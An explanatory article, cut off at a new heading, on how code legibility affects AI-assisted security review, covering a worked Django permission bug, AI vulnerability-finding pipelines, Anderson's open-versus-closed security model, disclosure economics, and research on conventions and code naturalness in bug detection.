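# Code that AI reviewers can read: what it does for security and oversight

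## What it means for code to be legible to an AI reviewer

Source code is the text programmers write to specify what a program does. Security review, or auditing, means reading it for mistakes that would let someone misuse the program. For decades people did this with help from automatic scanners. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and code, now do part of it. An *AI reviewer* is a language model, usually with tools for running programs, that reads code to find flaws on behalf of the people who maintain it.

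*Legibility* is how easily a reader, human or AI, can work out what a piece of code is meant to do and what it actually does. A security reviewer needs to know both, because a flaw is usually a difference between the two. Programmers can make code more legible by using clear names, comments and documentation, and by building on components that readers already know. Some engineers and security firms argue that programmers should do this to improve security, but attackers can also use language models to read the code.

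### One permission check, written twice

Suppose a company's website lets customers download their invoices. The function below, a named piece of Python code, controls who can download each one. It uses Django, a free toolkit for building websites.

```python
from django.core.exceptions import PermissionDenied

def download_invoice(user, invoice):
    """Only the invoice's owner or billing staff may download it."""
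    is_owner = invoice.owner == user
    is_billing_staff = user.has_perm("billing.view_invoice")
    if not (is_owner or is_billing_staff or user.is_authenticated):
        raise PermissionDenied
    return invoice.file
```

Here is the same check without the clear names and without Django:

```python
def f3(u, x):
    if x.o != u.i and not u.m & 6:
        return None
    return x.d
```

Both versions mistakenly let anyone with an account download anyone's invoice. The first checks `is_authenticated`, which in Django means that the user has logged in. A reader can catch the mistake by comparing that condition with the programmer's comment, the line in triple quotation marks three lines above it. In the second version, the number 6 combines two permissions, 4 for billing staff and 2 for anyone who has logged in. The number should have been 4, but a reader can't learn that from the function,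 because the meanings of those numbers are recorded elsewhere in the company's code, if at all.

The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not permit. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. Here the exploit would just be a request from an ordinary account for a stranger's invoice. In bigger programs, it is much harder to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise the Firefox browser. Firefox handles web pages inside isolated processes, and an attacker generally has to chain several exploits to get out. Mozilla's engineers assume that certain kinds of memory error could be exploited and fix them, mostly without building an exploit to check.

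A *repair*, or patch, is a code change that removes a vulnerability and keeps the software working. In the first version, the programmer deletes `or user.is_authenticated`. In the second, the programmer changes a 6 to a 4. This edit is smaller but riskier, because it is correct only if 4 means what the programmer thinks it means.

Django is a *library*, code that programmers call instead of writing their own. It is also a *framework*, a library big enough to determine the overall structure of a program. Strictly speaking, a *standard library* is the one that comes with a programming language. For a reviewer, a more useful category is any widely used and maintained code, including common third-party libraries and frameworks. Programmers who use such code develop *conventions*, shared habits of naming, structure or library use that readers can rely on. For example, the label `billing.view_invoice`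 follows the convention of naming the part of the website first and the permitted action second.

Familiar code also helps a reader dismiss *false positives*, which are reported flaws that aren't real. Suppose a reviewer complains that `is_billing_staff` could still be true for a clerk whose account the company has disabled. Django's `has_perm` returns `False` for inactive accounts, so anyone who knows Django can dismiss the complaint at once. They would have to read more code to judge the same complaint about `f3`.

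The example overstates the advantage of the tidy version, because comments go out of date. A reader who believes an outdated comment and skims the condition will miss the flaw. *Boredom Over Beauty*, an essay by the blockchain software auditing firm Asymmetric Research, treats this drift as an advantage. It argues that a mismatch between comment and code is a clue that the programmer intended something else, and that language models can often spot it. Experiments can test whether a model notices the mismatch or simply believes the comment.

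### How an AI reviewer works

In early attempts, AI reviewers only read code, and they became useful when they could also test their guesses about it. Mozilla tried the reading-only method with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk parts of its code and found that false positives made it impractical at scale. A false report takes almost no effort to generate, but a maintainer may need hours to refute it.

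In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version of the procedure, which they used at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Mythos is Anthropic's model for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

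The team puts a program and its source code into a container with no internet connection. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or takes in raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then examine different files, starting with the most promising, with a prompt that essentially asks them to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats these steps as needed. It then either concludes that there is no bug or writes a report with steps to reproduce one. A final copy of the model checks whether the reported bug is real and important, which filters out findings that are technically valid but trivial.

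Other reviewers follow much the same loop. Mozilla, which fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single Firefox release, tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. OpenAI's commercial service, *Codex Security*, first draws up what OpenAI calls a "threat model", an account of what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed, which the maintainers can read and correct. The service then tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in isolation before showing it to anyone, and proposes a patch that people review before the code is changed.

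Legibility matters more for some of these steps than for others. To rank files, draw up a threat model or form a guess, the reviewer must understand what the code is for. Testing the guess can be more mechanical, at least for memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The checking tool AddressSanitizer flags many such errors as the program runs, regardless of what the programmer intended. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify.

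The invoice flaw is a different kind of problem. The website runs without crashing but gives a file to the wrong person, and a reviewer can identify that as a flaw only if it can establish who was supposed to get the file. That information has to come from names, comments, documentation or a person. Mozilla mentions a related Firefox bug in which the reviewer had to reason about how far the program should trust a particular input, and describes that reasoning as difficult to automate. Legibility therefore probably matters more for mistakes about permission and trust than for memory errors, and a result about one kind of flaw may not apply to the other.

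### Legible, visible, uniform

Arguments about readable code and security often confuse legibility with two other properties. *Visibility* is about who can obtain the source code. *Uniformity* is how much different programs share libraries, patterns and structure.

Code can be visible without being legible. Websites send program code to every visitor's browser, but many first run it through a tool that shortens names and removes spacing, so few people can follow it. Code that someone has deliberately made hard to read without changing its behavior is called *obfuscated code*. Even code that is both visible and uniform can be hard to read, such as a shortened copy of a popular library that is identical on thousands of websites.

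Secret code can be orderly. Google keeps more than a billion lines of code in an internal repository where tens of thousands of engineers work, and shared frameworks handle tasks such as checking permissions. Outsiders cannot browse the repository, but its order helps new employees from their first day. Code can also be legible without being uniform. If the invoice company wrote its own permission module with plain names, good tests and a manual, a newcomer might understand it in an afternoon, even though no other company would run it.

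Visibility also comes in degrees. A program with secret source code still reaches its buyers as machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out, and Carlini and colleagues tried Mythos Preview on closed-source software as well. Machine code is much less legible than source code, so keeping the source secret gives some protection, but a good deal less than running the program only on its owner's machines, where outsiders get neither.

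Legibility and uniformity are the hardest pair to distinguish, because standardisation is one of the main ways to make things legible. Asymmetric Research takes the term "legibility" from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments made societies legible to officials by standardising measures and surnames. Scott warned that this can destroy useful local knowledge and variety. The firm accepts this warning in general but argues that in security the gains from standardisation outweigh the losses.

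That may be right, but it doesn't separate the two reasons the first invoice function is easier to read than the second. Its names and comment describe what the programmer wanted, and would do so even in a program that resembled no other. Its use of Django helps only because the reader has seen Django before. Descriptive names and comments can therefore make code legible without making it resemble other code, but familiarity depends on resemblance because readers get to know a library by seeing it in many places.

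### Where the idea comes from

The argument that readable code is safer predates AI reviewers. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, makes it carefully in a chapter on understandability. It calls a system understandable to the extent that a person with the right technical background can reason accurately and confidently about the system's behaviour and its invariants. An invariant is a property that holds whatever happens around the system, including under attack. For example, many systems need to ensure that only authorised users can reach the stored data. If a programmer forgets an access check, that property is no longer an invariant and the system has a vulnerability.

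Running some tests and reading parts of the code is an easy way to check that an invariant holds, but the authors think it gives little confidence. Mathematical proof takes far more work, and they cite a proof for one small operating-system core that took about 20 person-years. Understandable design falls between the two. A central framework checks permissions for every request according to one policy, so application programmers cannot forget the check. A reviewer then has to understand the framework and the settings of the particular service, but need not read every function in it. If each team made its own arrangements, an auditor would have to read all the code by hand, and some of it would probably go unread or be wrong.

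A later chapter on writing code shows how much this can reduce the work. Google's database library accepts only queries that programmers wrote out in the source code, which rules out a common class of vulnerability in which a stranger's input becomes part of a database command. A few programs need exceptions. One engineer, working part-time and in rotation, reviews new uses of these exceptions and other restricted features for hundreds to thousands of developers. This account comes from people who ran the system, and they had human reviewers in mind.

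Nate B. Jones's video *271 Vulnerabilities* (May 2026) applied the idea to AI. Jones, a commentator on AI, argued that "comprehensibility is about to become a security property". On this view, a good codebase is readable so that "friendly machines" can attack it before hostile ones do. Small modules are easier to constrain, explicit permission boundaries are easier to test, and clear specifications give a model something to check the code against. Messy code may be harder to make safer with these tools. Jones's newsletter post *271 bugs found in Firefox, zero written by a human attacker* makes the stronger claim that the tools cannot operate on a system that nobody can read. Jones gave teams four or five months to tidy up, a period that ended around October.

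This is commentary, not backed by measurements. It assumes that whatever confuses people also confuses models, which is plausible and testable. Mozilla wanted readable code for a different reason, human oversight. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's description of human-comprehensibility as "an essential property to maintain". Thoughtworks' *Code you don't understand is a liability you can't defend* adds that the whole running system has to be comprehensible, not just the text. For example, a perfectly clear `download_invoice` doesn't help if another function lets customers change an invoice's owner.

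### Three claims to test

Google's engineers, Asymmetric Research and Jones all hold that legible code is easier to audit. If they are right, an AI reviewer should find more real flaws, raise fewer false alarms or need less effort when code has clear names, good documentation and familiar libraries. A fair test would compare the same code with and without those features. Comparing different projects cannot easily isolate the effect of legibility, because projects with more legible code may also have more money, more tests and better programmers.

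The same reasoning suggests that legible code is easier to attack. Jones bases the case for readable code on AI that works for defenders, but an attacker's AI can read the same small modules and clear specifications if it has access to them. Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. After reading the code, an attacker still needs an exploit that works against the other defences in place, while a defender needs a repair that breaks nothing, so help with reading could be worth more to one side than to the other.

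The last claim is that the standardisation that makes code legible also spreads shared flaws. The extreme case is a *monoculture*, in which so many systems share a component that one flaw affects them all. Adkins and colleagues concede that attackers may find mistakes in a framework itself, but reply that engineers can then fix the problem in one or a few places. That is a strong answer inside a single company's repository, but elsewhere every organisation has to install the fix for itself. Jones points to office appliances, abandoned components and old versions of Android that stay vulnerable long after a fix exists. The mistake in `f3` exposes one company's invoices, while a similar mistake in Django's `has_perm` could expose the customers of every website that relies on it.

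## Theory: does help to both sides cancel out?

If legible code is easier to search for flaws, it helps attackers who can obtain it as well as defenders, and the two effects might cancel out. In 2002, during a debate about whether publishing source code makes programs safer, the security engineer Ross Anderson worked out when they would. His paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* calls a system "open" or "closed" according to how hard it is to find vulnerabilities in it. Anderson mostly had access to source code in mind, but his definition covers anything that makes vulnerabilities easier to find, including legibility.

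### Anderson's symmetry argument

Anderson started from *reliability growth theory*, which engineers use to predict how often software will fail after a given amount of testing. A large system will not run for 100,000 hours between failures unless people have tested it for at least that long. Testers find the easy bugs first, so each improvement takes longer than the one before. After ten minutes they might find a bug that shows up every ten minutes on average, and after half an hour, with some luck, one that shows up every 42 minutes.

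Suppose that random testing triggers a particular flaw r times per hour on average. The chance that the flaw survives t hours of testing is e^(−rt), so it adds r × e^(−rt) to the expected failure rate afterwards. In a large program, flaws vary enormously in how easy they are to trigger. Anderson shows that when testers remove every flaw they find, the total over all the remaining flaws comes to roughly

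E ≈ K/t

Here E is the failure rate after t hours of testing, and K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate. In security, a "failure" is someone finding a vulnerability, so an attacker can expect to search for about t/K hours before finding one.

Suppose the code becomes λ times harder to search. Defenders who spend t hours on it remove only the flaws they would otherwise have removed in t/λ hours, so they leave more behind. Attackers also get only as much done in an hour as they would otherwise have done in 1/λ of an hour. The two factors of λ cancel, so attackers still need about t/K hours.

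This worked example uses K = 1, 10,000 hours of searching by defenders, and λ = 5. That value of λ is the top of the range Anderson cites for mature systems in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). The table gives the time an attacker should expect to need.

| | Attackers read the legible version | Attackers read the illegible version |
|---|---|---|
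| **Defenders searched the legible version** | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| **Defenders searched the illegible version** | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

Legibility matters a great deal, but only when the two sides read different versions of the code. A company that keeps tidy source code for itself and ships only machine code is aiming for the 50,000 hours. A company whose engineers struggle with their own code, while an attacker has a tool that reads it easily, ends up with 2,000 hours.

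Anderson's result depends on ideal conditions, so openness may still matter in practice. The result assumes that there are many flaws, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that defenders fix each one immediately. The 2005 chapter compares it to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised very different amounts, and the theorem helps explain why by identifying the conditions that failed.

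The cancellation is also an average over easy and hard flaws. A single flaw adds r × e^(−rt) to the failure rate. Making that flaw slightly easier to find lowers its contribution if defenders have already searched for longer than its average discovery time, and raises it if they have not. These gains and losses balance in Anderson's typical program, but they need not balance in every program.

Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million flaws that each take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who search for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that they have removed the one the attacker found is about one in a thousand. If greater legibility makes the code five times easier to search, this system becomes less safe, because the attacker needs only 200 hours while the defenders have still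 removed only half a percent of the flaws.

The same formula gives the opposite answer for a program with only ten flaws that each take 10,000 hours to find. After 10,000 hours of searching, defenders leave 3.7 flaws on average, and an attacker would need about 2,700 hours to find one. If searching is five times easier, defenders leave 0.07 flaws on average, and an attacker would need almost 30,000 hours. Legible code therefore favours defenders if they can find nearly all the flaws.

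### Do the flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that repairs use up a program's supply of flaws. He used records from a public vulnerability database to measure how quickly people found flaws in four programs as the programs aged: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If repairs were using up the supply, discoveries should have slowed down, but none of the four showed a reliable decline. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year in which programmers introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The reading of the data most favourable to depletion gave vulnerabilities a half-life of around three years, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

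This matters because a repair also tells attackers about the flaw. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability that nobody else knows about. Announcing it along with a repair leads to some attacks on people who are slow to install the repair. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and no attacker ever finds the flaw, there is no cost. If an attacker does find it, there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, and then the public ones anyway. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

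p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 80%. When the supply of flaws is nearly endless, p is close to zero, and Rescorla concluded that routine disclosure might do more harm than good.

Tödtmann (2004), in a mailing-list reply to *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, objected that Rescorla assumed attackers were a small group breaking into systems by hand. If they instead release a worm, a program that spreads by itself, they can do great damage during the secret phase, so a much smaller p is enough to justify disclosure. AI reviewers probably raise p as well. Rescorla assumed that different researchers look in different places, but attackers and defenders who run similar models on the same readable code seem more likely to find the same flaws.

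Ozment and Schechter challenged Rescorla's data in *Milk or Wine* (2006) because the database did not reliably record when a flaw had first appeared. They used source code and its history to date the flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. Their study covered seven and a half years and fifteen versions. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the first version's vulnerabilities by the end.

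So the supply of old flaws shrank, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of them. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model the discovery rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does in Anderson's formula.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell as both programs aged. But newly written code did not reliably improve, and a project that keeps adding code also keeps adding flaws.

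On balance this evidence favours depletion, at least in old code that people search carefully. Its main weakness is that nobody measured effort, and reports of old flaws would also fall if researchers lost interest. An estimate like 67.6% also covers only the flaws that people could find with the tools of the time. Claude Mythos Preview has since found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, after decades of human audits. In Anderson's terms, a better reviewer lowers λ for everyone, and makes it practical to find many flaws that earlier searches mostly missed.

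### Where the symmetry breaks

Defenders can search their code before anyone else sees it. Anderson thought this head start was worth little, because a few dozen paid testers have the product for perhaps a year before tens of thousands of outsiders start testing it. If access to the source makes each of 50 insiders as effective as 100 outsiders, together they do the work of 5,000, and 50,000 outsiders will match their year of work in about five weeks. But insiders were scarce because companies had to pay them. A company that can run thousands of copies of an AI reviewer can do a much larger share of the searching before release.

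The head start is also temporary. Livshits (2026) points out in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that code that is secure against today's models may not be secure against next year's. The warning is about AI-written code, but it applies to any program that stays in use for years. A defender would have to repeat the search whenever a much better model appears, ideally before attackers can use it.

Attackers have their own advantage because they need to find only one flaw. Anderson made this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), using an attacker called Paddy and a version of Windows with a million bugs. Even if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy just has to recruit about 100 helpers. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the popular version, that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect, because it suggests that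 anything short of perfection is worthless and leaves out everything a security team does besides removing bugs. An attacker targeting Firefox, for example, usually has to chain several exploits together. Attackers do have this advantage against a program with a single line of defence, but it shrinks as defenders add more.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a repair and users install it. Anderson's 2005 chapter cites a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also have good reason to delay an update, because it can stop a critical system from working. At the time, most attacks over networks used vulnerabilities that already had a repair. Attackers who rely on those vulnerabilities gain little from code that is easier to search, and defenders would gain more from installing repairs faster.

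Cheap AI searches make the wait for repairs more important. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, break the defenders' work into stages and put a cost on each. If a reviewer produces N reports and a fraction p of them are real, the cost per real flaw is

(G + V) / (N × p)

where G is the cost of generating the reports and V the cost of checking them. AI can make G very small without doing much about V. If people spend two hours checking each of 100 reports and 20 are real, every real flaw takes ten hours of checking, before anyone has written a repair. Attackers have to check their candidates too, but they don't have to review a patch, release it or keep customers' systems working. Legible code could help defenders more than attackers here, because writing a safe repair requires an understanding of what the rest of the program is supposed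 to do.

The two sides also have different budgets and tools. Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can gather at any bank on the frontier while the sheriff's men have to guard all of them. For example, volunteers are unlikely to examine an obscure Linux device driver as closely as a hostile government might. A large community may include somebody who enjoys that kind of work, but a project can't count on it. AI reviewers should help because a project can run them on code that volunteers find dull, although someone still has to pay for them.

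Livshits argues that attackers will often have the advantage if they have a stronger model, better hardware or some insight about where to look. Defenders have to search within a fixed budget and without disrupting their own systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. Many of the most important flaws appear only under rare combinations of conditions, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. Often the search just never tested those conditions.

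In Anderson's model, a flaw that takes 10,000 hours to find on average will survive a 1,000-hour search about 90% of the time. If the code is five times easier to search, the flaw still survives about 61% of the time. Legibility therefore makes a failed search stronger evidence that the flaw is absent, but nowhere near enough to rule out a flaw this hard to find. Livshits argues, without an experiment, that developers should build hard security constraints into code generation instead of relying on searches afterwards.

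Everything so far concerns how fast people find flaws, but K can change too. Anderson notes that programmers who expect others to read their code may write it more carefully, so that it is smaller, less complex and easier to maintain. If the habits that make code legible also prevent mistakes, K falls. Halving K doubles the time an attacker needs, even if the attacker reads the code as easily as the defenders do. Google's restricted database library works this way, ruling out a whole class of vulnerability before anyone reviews the code.

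Flaws can also be related, so that finding one makes the next easier to find. Banks used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about twenty years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to their rather obscure design. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept attackers away, but also people who might have helped to fix the processors.

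### A queue of open vulnerabilities

Anderson's formula has no delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) build their model around this delay in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. Vulnerabilities join a queue when someone discovers or creates them. Each one leaves when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it, whichever happens sooner. Defenders have limited capacity, so a longer queue leaves less effort for each flaw. It also helps attackers by giving them more targets.

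The analysis of AI uses a simple version of the model in which events happen at random around fixed average rates. Without AI, five vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time and defenders can repair 2.5. AI then speeds up either both sides or only the attack side by a factor of four. In both cases, vulnerabilities also arrive four times as often.

| | Arrivals | Repair capacity | Exploited flaws | Share of arrivals exploited |
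|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| **AI on both sides** | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 41% |
| **AI for attack only** | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 66% |

When AI speeds up both sides, the queue does not get longer and each vulnerability is as likely to be patched in time as before. But everything happens four times as fast, so there are four times as many successful attacks per month. The paper's introduction calls this kind of increase "superlinear", but its figures for the symmetric case rise by a factor of exactly four. Successful attacks rise more, by a factor of about 6.4, when AI speeds up only the attack side.

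The absolute numbers look too low. If five flaws arrive and defenders can repair at most 2.5, attackers must eventually get at least the other 2.5. The same calculation gives at least 10 and 17.5 for the other two cases. The ordering stays the same, so the qualitative result still holds.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that new vulnerabilities keep arriving four times as fast forever. That makes sense if AI helps people write flawed code faster, or if the supply of old flaws is practically endless, as Rescorla suspected. But if AI is mostly finding a limited stock of old flaws, the surge will end. If both sides had AI, attackers would then exploit the same total number of flaws as without AI, only sooner. If only attackers had it, they would exploit more in total, because defenders would patch a smaller share in time.

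Repair capacity can also matter a lot in the model. In another example, 100 vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time, and doubling repair capacity from 100 to 200 cuts the number that attackers exploit from 6.79 to 0.29. If legible code lets maintainers write and check repairs faster, that could help more than finding flaws faster, which by itself only lengthens the repair queue.

Yun and colleagues compared the full model with records of 4,410 vulnerabilities from 260 open-source projects, and the model reproduced the size of the backlog well. Very long repair times were common, so some flaws stay open far longer than an average would suggest. The records contain no attacks, so the comparison tests how the model treats repair but not its predictions about exploits.

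### Which facts would settle it

One way to test whether flaws run out is to run the same AI reviewer repeatedly on the same code, with the same computing budget each time, and fix what it finds after each run. If flaws are being depleted, the number of real flaws found per run should fall. Counts of repairs alone cannot show this. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people repairing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. A year with few repairs might just mean that fewer people were working. Effort is easier to account for in the AI test, because a computing budget is easy to record while human effort is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

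The overlap between independent searches would help estimate how many flaws are left. Suppose two reviewers each find 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 flaws that reviewers of this kind can find, but if only one is the same, it probably has about 10,000. High overlap would also mean attackers are likely to rediscover what defenders find, and the probability of that rediscovery is the p in Rescorla's inequality. Two copies of the same model may overlap because they share blind spots, so the estimate is more reliable when the reviewers differ.

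Anderson's cancellation holds only if legibility speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor. An experiment could test this by giving the same models a readable and an unreadable version of one program, and measuring separately how much faster they find flaws, build exploits and write repairs with the readable version. Existing experiments cover part of this by scoring models on both attack and repair.

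Finally, records of real attacks could show which delay matters most. If attackers mainly use flaws that already have a fix, as Anderson reported in 2005, then installing fixes faster would do more good than making code more readable. If they increasingly use flaws that maintainers don't know about, it matters more who searches first and with which model. In 2026 some defenders got the strongest tools before the public did, and the vulnerability records from that period give a first indication of how much that head start helps.

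## Measurements: why regular code and familiar libraries are easier to check

Anderson's model uses one number, λ, to represent everything that makes code easier or harder to search. Research on automatic checkers, much of it older than AI reviewers, suggests why shared habits should affect that number. When most of a program follows a habit, the exceptions are worth checking, even if the checker has no information about the habit's purpose. Programmers can also adopt habits that let a checker rule out a whole kind of mistake.

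### Finding mistakes by finding exceptions

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in two operating systems, Linux and OpenBSD, without first listing the rules the code should follow. No such list existed for Linux, because the hundreds or thousands of programmers who built up its conventions had written down almost none of them. The team's checker had to infer the rules from the code.

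It treats each line as evidence of what the programmer believed. Some beliefs can be inferred with certainty. For example, a programmer who uses a pointer (a value that holds the memory address of some data) to fetch data must believe that the pointer isn't empty. One Linux driver tested whether a pointer called `card` was empty and, if it was, tried to print details from `card`. Those lines contradict each other, so there is a mistake whatever the programmer intended.

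Other beliefs are only probable. If a program calls `lock` and later `unlock`, the pairing could be a coincidence. If the same pairing occurs in 999 places out of 1,000, it is probably a rule, and the last place is probably a bug. To rank such cases, the team used a standard statistical score:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply and e is the number that follow it. The team usually set p₀, the share it expected to follow a rule, to 0.9. The score rises when there are more examples and when fewer of them are exceptions. A person reads the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first and stops when too many turn out to be false positives.

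For example, the unreadable invoice function, `f3`, compares a user's permissions with 6 when it should use 4. Suppose the company has 200 functions that hand out billing documents, and the other 199 all use 4. The table compares the rule that such functions use 4 with some other rules the checker might consider.

| Possible rule | Places that follow it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare permissions with 4** | 199 of 200 | 4.5 |
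| **The same rule in a much smaller program** | 19 of 20 | 0.7 |
| **Write to the log before sending a document** | 120 of 200 | −14.1 |
| **Compare with 4, when four teams number permissions differently** | 60 of 200 | −28.3 |

In the first row, the 6 stands out even to a checker that doesn't know what either number means. The smaller program also has only one exception, but too few examples to make it very suspicious. The logging pattern is probably just a habit. The flaw is still there in the last row, but the checker can't see the rule it breaks until somebody works out that the four numbering schemes mean the same thing.

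So regular code can be easier to check even when its names are terrible. It only has to be regular within one program. The exception would still show up even if the company's numbering were unlike anyone else's.

One of the team's checkers looked for functions that sometimes fail and return a null pointer, which the calling code has to test for. It first assumed that every function could fail, then counted how often programmers tested the result. In Linux and OpenBSD it found 195 bugs, with 37 false positives. Of those bugs, 116 involved functions that the team hadn't known could fail, so a list of rules from its earlier work would have missed them.

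Descriptive names also helped. To find code that used memory after releasing it, the team could in principle have tested every function as one that might release memory. That took too much computing, so the checker considered only functions with suggestive names, such as those containing "free" or "dealloc". Checking the 14 top-ranked functions turned up 23 errors and 11 false positives. Another checker dismissed false positives by looking for variables named `from_user` or `to_user`, which marked code that could safely skip a precaution.

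One of the worst errors involved a function that broke a convention. Most functions that return pointers signal failure with a null pointer, but this one returned an error number encoded as a pointer, and programmers had to remember a special test for it. In one place somebody used the ordinary test, so the program treated a failure as a success. Engler and colleagues call the mistake understandable. It suggests that familiar conventions prevent some mistakes as well as expose them.

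The method assumes that programmers are usually right, but a Linux programmer copied the same mistake into seven places in one file. If enough people copy a mistake, the checker will learn it as the rule and report the correct code as the exception. An exception can also be deliberate, like a billing document that the company wants every customer to see.

Linux and OpenBSD publish their source code, so an attacker could have counted the same function calls, and nothing here directly favours defenders. In Anderson's terms, a consistent coding habit lowers λ for everyone who can read the program.

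### How predictable is code?

Counting how often code follows a rule works when we know what kind of rule to look for. A language model can learn patterns more generally, by learning which pieces of code tend to follow which. *On the Naturalness of Software*, a 2012 paper by Hindle and colleagues, tested this with the simple language models of the time, which counted short sequences of tokens (small units of text such as names, numbers or brackets).

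If a model gives the next token a probability p, that token carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. A model that had learned the billing company's habits might give 4 a probability of 0.995 and 6 a probability of 0.005. The 4 would then carry 0.007 bits and the 6 about 7.6 bits. The *cross-entropy* of a passage, or *entropy* for short, is the average surprise over its N tokens:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token given its context)

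*Perplexity* expresses the same thing as a number of choices, 2^H. At 2 bits, the model is as unsure as if it had to pick each token from 4 equally likely ones, and at 8 bits, from 256.

Hindle and colleagues trained models on 90% of a body of text and tested them on the remaining 10%. For English, entropy levelled off just under 8 bits. For ten Java projects it was much lower, in some cases under 2 bits. Part of the difference might reflect Java's strict grammar, so they also trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every model predicted its own project better than the others, which means it had learned patterns specific to that project as well as those common to Java.

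They found something similar in applications for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. When they trained and tested a model on the same kind of application, such as mail programs, entropy was about 3 to 4.5 bits. When they trained it on one kind and tested it on another, entropy was about 5 to 5.5 bits. Much of what makes code predictable is therefore specific to a project or a field, so code can be predictable without standardising everything, and a reviewer can learn a project's patterns by reading the rest of its code.

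*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) tested whether surprising code was more likely to be wrong, using 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. The study identified fixes by words such as "bug" or "error" in the programmer's description of the change. The lines that a fix removed counted as buggy, and the study compared them with the rest of the code.

In fixes that removed one or two lines, the buggy lines averaged 1.67 to 1.80 bits more entropy than other lines, which means their tokens were typically slightly less than a third as probable. When the team included all fixes that removed up to 30 lines, the gap shrank to 0.80 to 0.84 bits. Larger fixes probably also remove lines that aren't buggy, which would dilute the difference.

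Repairs also tended to make code more ordinary. In Netty, a toolkit for network programs, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess` three times in similar places. Correcting the call lowered the line's entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits, a drop in perplexity from about 62 choices to 2.5.

Raw entropy was a weak guide to where to look for bugs. For a reviewer with time to read 5% of the lines, choosing the most surprising ones scored only 17% better than choosing at random. Some kinds of line, such as those that introduce new names, are always surprising. After the team adjusted for this, and for which kinds of line had contained bugs before, the method scored more than twice as well as random choice, roughly level with two widely used bug-finding tools.

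Some bugs look ordinary to the model. In one example, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The model had already seen the copied text, so it did not score it as unusual. The correction was new to the project, and entropy went *up* by 5.75 bits. In another example, a harmless logging line looked suspicious only because it was new.

Ray and colleagues studied all kinds of bugs, only some of which were vulnerabilities. A missing permission check, for instance, leaves no unusual token in the code. Code can also have low perplexity without being good, and a later study built around CodeHealth, a score for how easy code is to maintain, reported a null result for perplexity. Predictability therefore gives a reviewer a modest clue about where to look first.

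### Rules written for the checker

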